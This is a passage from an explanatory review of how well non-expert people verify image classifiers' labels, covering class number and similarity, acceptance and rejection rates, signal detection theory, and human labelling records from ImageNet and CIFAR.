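# Can non-experts check an image classifier? How the number and similarity of classes affect human verification

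## What it means to check a classifier's label

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list of classes. Where a wrong label would matter, a person can check the label against the picture and accept or reject it. This task is called verification. Much of the research on it examines how well lay users, meaning participants with no special training in the subject of the images, verify labels when there are many classes or when the classes look alike.

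Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, gave this task to people they recruited online. In one trial, the participant saw a photograph of a bird, the label "lorikeet" and a confidence score, and answered Yes or No to whether the label was right. The correct answer was No, because the bird was a bee eater. The researchers had altered the photograph with small pixel changes computed to make the classifier fail, which they assumed were too slight to sway a person. Before each question, the participant read a short definition of the predicted class and saw three sample photographs of it, so even someone who had never heard of a lorikeet could check for its blue and orange pattern, which bee eaters lack.

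In such a study, a label counts as right only if it matches the reference label that comes with the photograph. Reference labels can be debatable. One photograph in the same study shows a conspicuous spider, but its reference label is "spider web", so the researchers count it as an error if a participant accepts the name of a spider.

A checker can fail by rejecting a correct label or by accepting a wrong one (over-reliance). The acceptance rate on correct labels (a) is the share of the classifier's correct labels that people accept, and the rejection rate on wrong labels (r) is the share of its wrong labels that people reject. Keeping the two rates separate helps because someone who always presses Yes has an a of 1 and an r of 0.

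### Where the label and the score come from

The classifiers in these studies are neural networks, programs trained on many photographs whose classes are known. Given a new photograph, the network computes one raw number for every class on its list. A function called softmax then turns these numbers into shares that add up to one, by raising the constant e to the power of each number and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Suppose the list holds only lorikeet, bee eater and jay, and the raw numbers are 4, 3 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, so the shares are about 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The class with the largest share becomes the label, here "lorikeet", and its share, about 70%, is the confidence score.

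This small network would still label a photograph of a teapot as one of the three birds, because the shares must add up to one over the list. The arithmetic also doesn't ensure that labels with a score of 70% are correct 70% of the time. Whether they are depends on the training, and the only way to find out is to measure it.

The score also depends on how finely the list of classes divides things up, which matters a good deal for dogs and birds. Nguyen and colleagues' instructions to participants included an example in which "labrador retriever" scored 30%. If most of the other 70% is on golden retrievers and similar breeds, the classifier is nearly certain that the picture shows a dog. To compare networks with people, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) added up the scores of all the fine classes in each everyday category, such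 as dog, and took the category with the highest sum as the network's decision. An earlier version of the work, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), took the single most probable fine class and translated it into its everyday category. The two rules can disagree. If one breed of cat scores 0.35 and three breeds of dog score 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15, adding up the scores gives "dog", while taking the top class gives "cat". A low score for a breed of dog may therefore reflect doubt about the breed but not about whether the picture shows a dog, and a checker who sees only the top label and its score cannot tell.

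### Checking a name and supplying one

Psychologists used naming and verification as separate tasks long before there were useful image classifiers to check. *Object Categories and Expertise* (Tanaka and Taylor, 1991) used both tasks with the same kind of participant. In the naming task, people saw a picture and named the object in it as quickly as they could. In the verification task, they saw a category name on a screen, then a picture two and a half seconds later, and pressed one key for true or another for false.

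To name a picture, a person must know that the class exists, remember the word for it and prefer it to every other class on the list. A person checking a classifier's answer is given one label and only has to decide whether it fits the picture. Someone who could never have come up with "bee eater" may still see that the bird is not a lorikeet. Checking also changes the odds of guessing correctly. A blind guess among 1,000 names has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, while a blind guess between Yes and No is right half the time, however many classes there are.

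Checking is not necessarily easy, because a wrong label is harder to reject the closer it is to the truth. Older psychology experiments need careful interpretation on this point. In the verification experiment in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories* (Rosch, Mervis and colleagues, 1976), every false name came from a quite different family of things, so a picture of a chair might follow the word "apple". Tanaka and Taylor took their specific false names from the same family (a picture of a robin after the word "crow"), but they had three judges choose the pairs with the greatest visual contrast. They did this because people become highly conservative about saying "true" when the false alternatives look very similar, as a retriever and a setter do.

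Classifiers tend to confuse similar classes. The wrong labels in Nguyen and colleagues' material include "shetland sheepdog" for a collie and "malamute" for an Eskimo dog. When a good classifier mislabels a dog, a lay user checking the label will face roughly the kind of similar pair that the psychologists deliberately avoided.

### Why people say "dog"

Most people asked what is in a photograph of a Gordon setter answer "dog", although they could also say "animal" and some could say "Gordon setter". Rosch and colleagues called this middle level the basic level. They proposed that it balances the benefit of having fine categories, which each predict many properties of their members, against the benefit of ignoring differences that don't matter for the purpose at hand.

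They stated the idea in terms of cue validity, the probability that a thing belongs to a category given that it has a certain cue. Feathers are a strong cue for "bird", while eyes are a weak one. The cue validity of a whole category is the sum of the validities of its attributes. Broad categories such as "furniture" score low because their members have little in common, and narrow ones such as "kitchen chair" score low because their members share most of their attributes with other chairs. "Chair", which lies between them, scores higher because its members share many attributes that other furniture lacks.

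To test this, the researchers had students list the attributes of things at each level and kept those that at least six of the 20 students in a group had written down. "Furniture" had three attributes. Chair, table and lamp averaged nine, and narrower kinds such as kitchen chair averaged only about ten. For living things, the researchers had expected the basic level to be cardinal, eagle and sparrow, as anthropologists' work on plant and animal names suggested. But the basic level for these students was "bird", which already had 11 attributes, while the three kinds of bird averaged only 14.7.

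Checking speed follows the same pattern, at least for man-made things and fruit. Rosch and colleagues' participants took 535 milliseconds on average to confirm a basic-level name, 591 for a broader one and 659 for a narrower one. The researchers suggested that people recognise the basic category first, then look for further attributes to confirm the specific kind.

A naming experiment by Tanaka and Taylor suggests that people often use an everyday name even when they know a more specific one. The researchers showed 12 dog experts and 12 bird experts pictures of both dogs and birds. Outside their own field, participants said "dog" or "bird" on 76% of trials and gave the specific name, such as "beagle", on 21%. These figures exclude the few pictures that a participant could not name specifically when asked afterwards, so participants knew the specific names they did not use. In their own field,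 they gave the specific name on 57% of trials and verified specific names as fast as everyday ones. The animals were common ones, though, such as robins and German shepherds, and not knowing the names must matter much more with a list of 120 breeds.

In Tanaka and Taylor's study, both experts and novices usually qualified the parts they listed for particular breeds and species, giving "floppy ears", for example, rather than just "ears". They qualified 78% of these parts, but only 14% of the parts they listed for "dog" or "bird". All dogs have ears and a coat, so checking a breed means judging their length, set or colour against a standard, and a lay user needs a source for that standard.

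### Many classes and similar classes

"Difficulty" covers two separate things, how many classes are on the list and how similar they are. Fine-grained classification means telling apart classes within one everyday category, such as dog breeds or bird species, and it may involve only a few classes.

The standard photograph collections show that the number of classes and their similarity can vary independently. The version of ImageNet that most studies use has about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, roughly half of which are man-made things. Many of the classes are very different from one another (a missile, a monastery, a caldron), but they also include 120 breeds of dog and other similar classes, such as "overskirt", "hoopskirt" and "gown". Stanford Dogs contains only those 120 breeds, and CUB-200 contains photographs of 200 bird species.

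Stanford Dogs has less than a fifth as many classes as ImageNet, and its classes are on average far more alike. Lay users also know much less about dog breeds than about household objects. Comparing people's accuracy on the two datasets therefore cannot by itself separate the effects of the number of classes, their similarity and users' unfamiliarity with them. Similarity and unfamiliarity are difficult to separate even in principle, because part of becoming an expert is learning to see differences that other people overlook.

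### What else the checker may see

Researchers have tried to help the checker by displaying something about how the classifier reached its label. Two kinds of display recur.

An attribution map is a heatmap over the photograph, with colour marking the regions that most affected the label. GradCAM finds these regions from the activity in one of the network's last layers and how strongly the label's score responds to that activity. Extremal Perturbation searches for the small set of pixels that most raises the score when the rest of the picture is hidden. For a photograph of an American coot in Nguyen and colleagues' material, GradCAM gives a broad patch of colour and Extremal Perturbation a narrow one. Both maps show the user only where the evidence lay. A patch of colour over a dog's face doesn't show which features of the face would identify the animal as a collie, and users need those features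 to tell one breed from another.

For the nearest-neighbour explanation, Nguyen and colleagues showed three photographs from the network's training set, chosen because the network's internal description of them was closest to its description of the new picture. All three come from the predicted class, so in the lorikeet trial the user sees three lorikeets and never a bee eater. The user can notice a mismatch but cannot compare the bird with the alternative. Every participant had also seen three samples of the predicted class beforehand, which the researchers drew at random from images the classifier got right with a score of at least 0.9, so even participants who received no explanation had seen what the class looks like.

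### What a rejection leaves behind

Suppose the participant correctly answers No to "lorikeet". The photograph now has no label. With only two classes, rejecting one would amount to choosing the other, but ImageNet has 999 other classes, and CUB-200 has 199.

Studies of verification usually count a correct rejection as a full success, so their accuracy figures measure the checker's decisions, not how many images end up with correct labels. In a hypothetical example, a classifier labels 100 photographs, 80 of them correctly. A checker who accepts 90% of correct labels (a = 0.9) and rejects 60% of wrong ones (r = 0.6) accepts 72 of the correct labels and rejects 8, and rejects 12 of the wrong labels and accepts 8. The checker makes 84 correct decisions, compared with 80 for accepting every label, but only 72 photographs now have a correct label, down from 80 before checking. Another 8 have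 a wrong label and 20 have none. With a more accurate classifier, the same checker could also make fewer correct decisions than accepting every label would.

Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens to the 20 rejected photographs. Someone assembling a clean collection can discard them, which raises the share of correct labels from 80% to 90%. If an expert names them all correctly, 92 of the 100 photographs end up with the right label, and the expert looks at only 20. The system could also offer its second choice and ask again, which helps if the true class tends to come second but requires another decision each time. Or the lay user could supply the right name, but that turns the task back into naming, and someone who has just rejected "lorikeet" may know nothing more specific than "bird".

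## What theory predicts about many classes, similar classes and the value of a check

The value of a check depends on how often the classifier is right as well as on how well people check. Let p be the classifier's accuracy, meaning the share of its labels that are correct. With a and r as before (the shares of correct labels accepted and of wrong labels rejected), people decide correctly on this share of all labels:

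p·a + (1 − p)·r

Accepting every label without looking gives the right decision in a share p of cases. Checking does better only if the wrong labels that people catch, (1 − p)·r, outnumber the correct labels that they reject by mistake, p·(1 − a). That is the same as requiring r/(1 − a) to be larger than p/(1 − p). The two policies tie when the classifier's accuracy equals

r / (r + 1 − a)

which is the break-even accuracy for that group of checkers.

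The invented checkers from before, with a = 0.9 and r = 0.6, have a break-even accuracy of 0.6/0.7, or about 86%. Given 1,000 labels from a classifier that is right 95% of the time, they catch 30 of the 50 wrong labels but miss the other 20 and reject 95 of the 950 correct ones. That makes 115 mistakes, compared with 50 if they had accepted every label. For less able checkers with a = 0.8 and r = 0.4, break-even is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. A check beats accepting every label only when most of the labels people reject are wrong. Someone who answers at random rejects correct and wrong labels equally often, so their break-even accuracy is 50% however often they say Yes.

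The formula gives both kinds of mistake equal weight. If accepting a wrong label does w times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, r becomes w·r in both places. With w = 5, break-even for the more able checkers rises from 86% to about 97%, so a check that adds more mistakes than it removes can still be worth having where accepted wrong labels do much more harm.

### Test sets in which half the labels are wrong

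Experimenters often use a balanced test set, in which about half of the labels are wrong regardless of how often the classifier is wrong in use. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, drew each participant's 30 trials from 300 correct and 300 wrong labels for birds, although the classifier was right about 89% of the time. At the real error rate, a participant would have seen only three or four wrong labels, too few to measure r.

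On a balanced set, the share of correct decisions is the average of a and r. In practice, a has much more weight because most labels are correct. Suppose one display makes people cautious (a = 0.80, r = 0.60) and another makes them trusting (a = 0.95, r = 0.35). The table gives the share of correct decisions at three levels of classifier accuracy.

| | 50% of labels correct | 75% correct | 90% correct |
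|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious checkers | 70% | 75% | 78% |
| Trusting checkers | 65% | 80% | 89% |
| Accepting every label | 50% | 75% | 90% |

The cautious display scores five points higher than the other display in the balanced experiment, but 11 points lower with a classifier that is 90% accurate. At that accuracy, both displays do worse than no check.

Something similar happens with real data. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people could follow or override an AI's advice, which was right on 75% of trials. Between the first and last of the four conditions, the share of correct advice that people followed rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while the share of wrong advice that they overrode fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. If the advice had been right only half the time and these rates had stayed the same, people would have decided correctly on about 56% of trials in both conditions. Because the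 advice was right on 75% of trials, correct decisions rose from about 62% to 67%, which is still below the 75% people would have reached by following all the advice.

If a paper reports a and r separately, readers can redo the calculation for any classifier accuracy. A single acceptance rate is much less useful. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow it 66.7% of the time. Their final accuracy could be 100%, if they override exactly the wrong recommendations, or as low as 33.3%. Even with both rates, the calculation assumes that people would behave the same way if errors were rare, and they may well check less carefully when nearly every label is right.

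### Telling right from wrong, and being willing to say Yes

Two groups can differ in a and r because one is better at seeing which labels are wrong, or only because one says Yes more readily. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. It assumes that the checker forms an impression of how well each label fits the picture, and accepts the label if that impression is above some cut-off. Impressions are assumed to vary from trial to trial following a normal distribution, with a higher mean for correct labels than for wrong ones.

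Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. At d′ = 0 the curves coincide and the checker can't tell correct labels from wrong ones. The response criterion, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. A negative c means that the checker leans towards Yes. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas, which in the notation used here are

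d′ = z(a) − z(1 − r)

c = −½ [z(a) + z(1 − r)]

where z turns a share into the matching point on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.9) = 1.28.

For a = 0.9 and r = 0.6, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.4) is −0.25, so d′ is 1.53 and c is −0.51. For a = 0.8 and r = 0.4, d′ is 0.59 and c is −0.55. The two groups are almost equally willing to say Yes (c) and differ almost entirely in sensitivity (d′).

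Similar classes should lower a checker's sensitivity, d′. If the classifier calls a collie a Shetland sheepdog, the wrong label fits the picture nearly as well as the right one would, so the curve for wrong labels moves up towards the curve for correct ones and d′ shrinks. A checker who keeps the same cut-off will accept more wrong labels, and one who raises it to compensate will reject more correct ones, because moving the cut-off doesn't restore sensitivity.

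An explanation could raise d′, for instance by drawing attention to the feature that separates two breeds, or it could just make the label seem more convincing, which shifts c. Suppose it leaves d′ at 1.53 but shifts c from −0.51 to −1.0. Then a rises to 0.96 and r drops to 0.41. Correct decisions fall from 75% to 68% on a balanced set, but rise from 87% to about 91% when the classifier is 90% accurate. The explanation would appear harmful in the first case and helpful in the second, although people's ability to tell correct labels from wrong ones has not changed.

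There is fairly good evidence that advice can shift the criterion, though it comes from other tasks. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a theme was present in a set of 16 words, with or without AI output that was 70% accurate. Compared with no assistance, a bare recommendation lowered c by 0.19 and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The type of assistance had no significant effect on d′ or overall accuracy. However, their c measures readiness to say that a theme is present, which isn't quite the same as readiness to accept a label. Each person also judged only 20 sets, so the study could easily have missed a small effect on d′. Applying the formulas to the rates in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* gives a similar pattern, with a small rise in d′, from 0.31 to 0.38, and a larger shift in c, from −0.31 to −0.56.

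People can also lean towards No. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied signal detection theory to ten datasets with over 41,000 human judgements, on subjects from skin cancer to faked videos. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer, people adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and 20% of cases where it was wrong. The small gap means sensitivity was poor, and people were also too reluctant to accept the AI's answer. Much of this reluctance probably came from the task, because these people had their own answer to defend, while a lay user looking at an unfamiliar bird usually has none.

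### How willing should a checker be?

If the curves have equal widths and both mistakes matter equally, the cut-off that gives the most correct decisions is

c = ln[(1 − p)/p] / d′

The more accurate the classifier, the more readily the checker should answer Yes. The break-even formula does not account for this shift because it treats a and r as fixed. Checkers working above their break-even accuracy could in principle do better by accepting more answers, so they need not stop checking.

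How much a checker could gain depends heavily on d′. With a classifier that is 90% accurate and d′ = 1.53, the best cut-off is at −1.43. The checker then accepts almost 99% of correct labels, catches a quarter of the wrong ones and decides correctly in 91.3% of cases, compared with 90% from accepting everything. With d′ = 0.59, the best cut-off is at −3.7, far out in the tail of both curves. The ideal checker would accept practically every label, and the gain over no check is too small to show after rounding. A weak checker can therefore add very little when the classes look alike and the classifier is good.

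Checkers seldom know p, which varies from picture to picture. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that when a system either raises an alarm or stays silent, the person should use a different cut-off for each output. By the same logic, a label with a high confidence score should get a more lenient check than one with a low score, provided that correct labels tend to have higher scores. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) derives cases in which people decide better with a less accurate AI because its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

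### What the number of classes does and does not change

A longer list makes naming harder even if no class on it resembles any other. The normal-curve model gives a sense of the size of the effect. Suppose a person names a picture by choosing the best-fitting name on the list, and the true name stands out from every rival by the same d′ of 1.53. With two names on the list, the person chooses correctly 86% of the time. With ten names this falls to 52%, and with 200 names to 13%, because with so many rivals one of them will often seem to fit better by chance. (The calculation treats the impressions as independent, which real look-alikes would not be.)

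Someone checking a single label does not have to consider the other 199 class names. The chance level stays at one half, and a and r stay at 0.9 and 0.6. In theory, then, the number of classes affects a check only indirectly, through other factors that tend to change as the list gets longer.

Adding classes to a list mainly makes it more likely that one of them closely resembles the true class. If each other class has a 1% chance of being a near double of the true class, a list of ten classes contains at least one near double about 9% of the time, and a list of 200 does so about 86% of the time. Real lists aren't random draws, and 120 dog breeds include far more near doubles than 120 household objects would.

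A longer list also contains more names that a lay user has never heard. Someone who doesn't know what a bee eater looks like has only a vague sense of how well the name fits, which lowers d′ even if no similar bird exists. Sample photographs of the class can partly offset this, and they help more with an unfamiliar but distinctive bird than with one that closely resembles another.

A longer list of classes also makes the classifier's task harder, because it has to choose among all of them. If it becomes less accurate, checkers have more errors to catch, and its accuracy may drop below the checkers' break-even accuracy. More classes can therefore make a check more worthwhile even if the checkers get no better or get worse.

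### Why a better classifier leaves harder errors

As a classifier improves, it tends to stop confusing dogs with teapots long before it stops confusing one terrier breed with another, so its remaining errors are mostly between similar classes.

The way a good classifier ranks classes is consistent with this. One of the networks that Nguyen, Chen and colleagues tested on 200 bird species ranked the right species first for 85.83% of photographs and in its top ten for 98.63%. Their breakdown by rank implies that when the network's first choice was wrong, its second was right about half the time, and the right species was in the top ten about 90% of the time. Ten species picked at random from the list would include the right one only 5% of the time. For a network that was about equally accurate on 120 dog breeds, the second choice was right in about 60% of errors.

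A network can rank a class highly even when it doesn't look much like the correct class to people. In their examples, the network mistook a lazuli bunting for an indigo bunting, a least tern for a Forster's tern, and a purple finch for an Anna's hummingbird. A lay user has some chance of catching the last mistake.

An invented example shows how this selection affects a check. Suppose people accept 90% of correct labels, reject 90% of far-fetched wrong labels and reject 40% of look-alike ones. A weak classifier makes 40 errors in 100, half of them far-fetched. People then reject 65% of its wrong labels (r = 0.65), so checking helps if the classifier's accuracy is below the break-even point of about 87%. Here it raises correct decisions from 60% to 80%. A better classifier makes only ten errors in 100, nine of them look-alikes. This lowers r to 0.45 and break-even to about 82%, which is below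 the classifier's 90% accuracy. Checking therefore reduces correct decisions from 90% to 85.5%, even though people are as good as before at judging each kind of label.

The acceptance rate on correct labels may change as well, since a better classifier also gets difficult photographs right, and people may doubt those labels. So we can't safely assume that either rate will be the same for a new classifier as for an old one. When a classifier is very accurate, some of its remaining "errors" will be cases where the reference label is debatable, and nobody could be expected to reject the classifier's label in those cases.

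### Can the pair beat both of its members?

In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) say that a person and a model show complementarity on a set of cases with known answers if their error together is lower than the error of either alone. They point out that one can establish this only after the true answers are known, and that a trivial gain counts as much as a large one. For lay users identifying bird species, the pair effectively has to make fewer errors than the model, since few lay users could name 200 species unaided.

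Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, study rules that combine a person's answer with a model's answer by using the confidence of each. They claim to have found exactly when such a rule can beat both the person and the model. According to their theorem, it can do so only if the error correlation is below a threshold. Error correlation is 0 when the two make mistakes independently and 1 when they are wrong on exactly the same pictures. For K classes, Guo and colleagues divide the two-class threshold by √(K − 1), so a threshold of 0.75 for two classes would shrink to 0.25 for ten classes and to about 0.05 for 200. If that were right, a lay person could almost never improve on a classifier with many classes.

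This is not a result to rely on. Guo and colleagues do not derive the division by √(K − 1). They say only that more classes give more ways to make different errors, which if anything suggests the opposite, because agreement is better evidence that both answers are right when two wrong answers seldom coincide. A pair can gain only on pictures where exactly one member is right, and the two accuracies and the error correlation determine how many of these there are, whatever K is.

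The two-class formulas also have problems. For two members who each have accuracy a (here not the acceptance rate), the printed threshold for correlation is a²/(1 − a). This exceeds 1 when accuracy is above about 62%, and since no correlation can exceed 1, the threshold then rules nothing out. Guo and colleagues note that the formula is exact only near chance, yet their worked examples use accuracies of 75% and 80%. Another of their formulas gives the largest possible gain when errors are independent. For two people who guess at random on a yes-or-no question, with confidence that carries no information, it gives a team accuracy of 75% instead of the correct 50%.

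The validation doesn't establish the claim. Guo and colleagues list observed thresholds of 0.74, 0.26 and 0.20 for 2, 10 and 16 classes, very close to their predictions, but don't explain how they measured them. They also report 4,000 human-AI pairs, although their 145 participants and 20 models can form only 2,900. Even if these results were reliable, tests with at most 16 classes would be weak evidence for a law about 200 or 1,000.

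Even without a special theory, the errors a person and a model share limit how accurate the pair can be. If each is right 80% of the time and they err independently, both are wrong on 4% of pictures, so even always choosing the correct answer when either one gives it would yield only 96% accuracy. With an error correlation of 0.8, both are wrong on about 17% of pictures and the maximum drops to 83%. Similar classes plausibly make errors more correlated, because the resemblance that misleads the classifier also misleads the person. In a verification task, this shows up as a low r.

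### When the person and the model know the same things

In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyze information instead of errors. In their model, the person and the AI each have some of many small, independent clues about an unknown quantity. The overlap λ is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. A person who combined all the clues correctly could never do worse with the AI's estimate than without it. But Amin and colleagues assume correlation neglect, in which the person treats the AI's estimate as independent evidence and so counts the shared clues twice.

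Measure the strength of the person's information by τH, of the AI's by τA and of what everyone knew beforehand by τ0, with T for the sum of the three. The assisted person's expected squared error is then

1/T + 2λτA/T²

The first term is the error if the two sources were independent, and the second is the penalty for overlap. Working through the algebra confirms the derivation. The formula implies that an AI of any strength helps the person if λ is below one half. Above one half, the AI helps only if τA exceeds (τ0 + τH)(2λ − 1), and a weaker AI increases the person's error.

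With τ0 = τH = 1 and λ = 2/3, for example, the person does better without the AI until τA reaches about 0.67. From there to about 1.11, the assisted person beats both the unaided person and the AI. Above 1.11, the AI does best alone. If λ is 0.75 or more, the assisted person never beats both.

The mathematics is sound, but it models a person who blends two estimates of a number on a continuous scale, with squared error as the loss. A checker picks Yes or No for a class from a list, and the model does not guarantee that its thresholds carry over to that task. The overlap λ may also be quite low, even though the person and the classifier look at the same photograph, because a lay user lacks most of what the classifier has learned about breeds. The assisted person can still do worse than the AI alone when overlap is low. With λ = 0.1 and τ0 = τH = 1, this happens once τA passes about 5.7.

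Something like double counting could plausibly happen in verification too. A user who sees a green, brightly coloured bird and the label "lorikeet" may take the match in colour as confirmation, even though the same colour led the classifier to that label. The user's Yes then adds little evidence that the label is right. Experiments would have to show how often this happens. Amin and colleagues report no human data and leave the measurement of overlap to future work.

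## Records of human labelling: how people do without a model's help

Researchers train and test classifiers on photographs that people have labelled. Records of this labelling show which classes people get wrong on their own. They also help separate the effect of the number of classes from that of their similarity, because some labellers chose among ten classes and others among 1,000. But the labellers never saw a name presented as a classifier's answer, so their mistakes show how well people know the classes but not how they respond to a classifier's suggestion.

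### Finding the right name among 1,000

The organisers of ImageNet's annual recognition contest measured human accuracy on the full list of classes in 2014–15. A labeller saw one photograph beside the list, which they could scroll through or search, and picked up to five classes. The list placed similar classes next to each other and showed 13 example photographs for each class. The organisers counted an answer as wrong only if none of the five picks matched the reference label (top-5 error). They scored GoogLeNet, the network that won the 2014 contest, the same way.

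Untrained people found the task extremely hard, most often because the right class never occurred to them. The organisers therefore relied on two people who practised first. One practised on 500 photographs, then labelled 1,500 new ones with an error rate of 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet. The other practised on 100, then labelled 258 with an error rate of 12.0%. They averaged about a minute per photograph, but some photographs of dogs, birds and monkeys took several minutes.

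The better labeller made 76 errors. The organisers attributed 28 of them (37%) to fine-grained confusion, such as mistaking one breed of dog for another, and 18 (24%) to not knowing that the right class was on the list. Another 12 came from photographs with several objects. A few arose because the 13 examples of a class did not cover its variety. For instance, someone who has seen only black Kelpies may wrongly rule out a brown one. GoogLeNet made 102 errors, of which only seven were fine-grained.

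Labellers are unaware that a class exists because the list is long, and hardly anyone would overlook one class out of ten. They confuse two terrier breeds because the breeds look alike, and would do so even if the list held only those two. Practice seems to help much more with the length of the list. The less practised labeller made about 15 errors in 258 photographs (6%) by overlooking a class, compared with only 1.2% for the more practised one. Their rates for all other errors were closer, at about 6% and 4%. With only one person at each level of practice, though, the difference may partly reflect the individuals.

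Someone who checks a label doesn't have to find its name on the list, so this kind of error should mostly disappear. But not knowing the list can still cause errors. A checker who has never heard of the Entlebucher, a breed that looks much like the Bernese mountain dog, has less reason to doubt the label "Bernese mountain dog".

The study also gives a rough idea of how often a person and a network fail on the same pictures, which limits what the two can achieve together. The better labeller and GoogLeNet both failed on 30 of the 1,500 photographs. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about five. The correlation between their errors is about 0.3. Up to 17 of the shared failures could be photographs with several objects or a wrong reference label, where neither had a fair chance, which leaves at least 13 others. However, the labeller's picks included the right class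 for 72 of the 102 photographs that GoogLeNet got wrong. A practised person with plenty of time therefore knew enough to correct most of the errors of a 2014 network.

### Scoring pictures that have several right names

A photograph of a desk may also show a screen, a mouse and a coffee mug, all of which are ImageNet classes. Top-1 accuracy allows one guess and one reference label, so someone who answers "screen" is marked wrong if the reference label is "desk". Top-5 accuracy, which allows five guesses, can be too lenient. ImageNet has five classes of turtle, so someone who can't tell them apart can pick all five and be marked right on every turtle image. The 2014–15 study therefore probably understates how often people confuse similar classes.

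In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020), Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues instead used multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches any of a photograph's right labels. To find those labels, three of the researchers reviewed every label that any of 72 networks had ranked first for 40,683 photographs. About 18% of the ImageNet photographs had more than one right label. The exact calculation of multi-label accuracy can vary. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024), for example, leaves out problematic photographs, gives credit for labels that reviewers marked as unclear, and averages the accuracies of the separate classes.

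Five of the researchers then took the test, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet and 1,000 from a later replication. They had trained for about two months, with special exercises on dogs, monkeys and insects, and had written a guide to 431 classes, so they were far from being lay users. During the test they could look at the guide and at 100 examples of any class. The best of the five had not taken part in the earlier review, so memory of the photographs doesn't explain that person's score.

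The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the ImageNet photographs, and between 97.0% and 99.1% on the 590 object classes alone. Leaving out only the 118 dog breeds raised their average by 1.9 percentage points. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that the five were right on about 75% to 86% of the dogs, while the best network Shankar and colleagues tested was right on about 92%. Of the ten photographs in the whole test that all five people got wrong, nine showed dogs and one showed a monkey.

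This is good evidence that the length of a list is not the main obstacle once people know the list. The five were nearly perfect on 590 kinds of object, even though the list also included 410 kinds of organism, but they still struggled with 118 breeds of dog that they had specially practised. They also seemed to notice when they were having difficulty. They scored between 97.6% and 99.5% on the photographs that typically took them a minute or less, which were about three quarters of the total. A lay user's hesitation over a label may also be a sign of difficulty, but someone who doesn't know that a very similar class exists has no reason to hesitate.

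In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) updated the sets of correct labels and rescored the best of the five people alongside two newer networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs.

| | All classes | Organisms | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human labeller | 97.4% | 95.4% | 99.0% |
| ViT-3B | 97.8% | 97.4% | 98.1% |
| Greedy Soups | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |

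The best network in 2020 scored 95.5% overall, below this person. By 2022, both newer networks had overtaken the person, entirely because of their results on organisms. The person and Greedy Soups differed by 0.2 points on objects, which is about one photograph and means very little. The three-point gap on organisms is about 12 photographs out of 410. Replacing the network's answers for animals with this person's would have lowered accuracy. Having the person check the network's labels might still have helped, but only if they rejected a label when there was a specific reason to doubt it.

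Vasudevan and colleagues also had a panel of five people review all 676 apparent errors that ViT-3B made on a larger set of about 20,000 photographs. The panel found that 298 were correct, unclear or the fault of the reference label. It accepted "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign, for example, only after working out the city from a bridge in the background. In 78% of the remaining 378 errors, the model confused similar classes or mistook something outside the list of classes for a similar class on it. The panel rated 41% of the 378 errors as major, meaning that they would be obvious to someone who understood the class definitions. The share was 36% for Greedy Soups, a more accurate model, but the difference was not significant. So even a model that is right about 98% of the time makes some errors that could be caught by an ordinary person who knows what the label means.

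### From ten classes to a hundred

Labels from ordinary crowd workers allow a more direct comparison of short and long lists of classes. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the 50,000 training photographs in each of two collections. CIFAR-10 has ten everyday classes, such as frog, ship and truck, and CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. The photographs in both are only 32 by 32 pixels. Workers mislabelled about 18% of the photographs in CIFAR-10 and 40.2% of those in CIFAR-100.

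For CIFAR-100, workers first chose one of 20 broad groups and then one of the roughly five classes within it. They chose the wrong group for 25.6% of the photographs, and the right group but the wrong class for about another 15%. So when they chose the right group, they chose the wrong class about one time in five. Choosing among about five similar classes thus led to about the same error rate as choosing among the ten more varied classes of CIFAR-10.

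The pattern of mistakes also points to similarity. For most of the 100 classes, the wrong answers went mainly to fewer than four others. If the length of the list alone caused the errors, they would be spread widely over it. Workers swapped "snake" and "worm" about 20% of the time, and mixed up "boy", "girl", "baby" and "man". In the ten-class collection, they confused trucks with cars much more often than most other pairs.

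The 90 extra classes may not account for all of the rise from 18% to 40%, because the photographs and the procedure also differed, and some of the broad groups were hard to recognise without knowing biology. Both error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary photographs, since the pictures were blurred and the base pay was three cents for every ten. Wei and colleagues rejected workers whose answers followed a fixed pattern but did not check answers against the true labels.

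Extra workers can correct many of these errors. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 photograph, and a majority vote cut the error rate from about 18% to 9%. All three were right on 59.8% of the photographs and agreed on 60.3%, so they all chose the same wrong label for only about 0.5%. With ten classes that are mostly easy to tell apart, people seldom all make the same mistake.

### Crowd workers and bird enthusiasts

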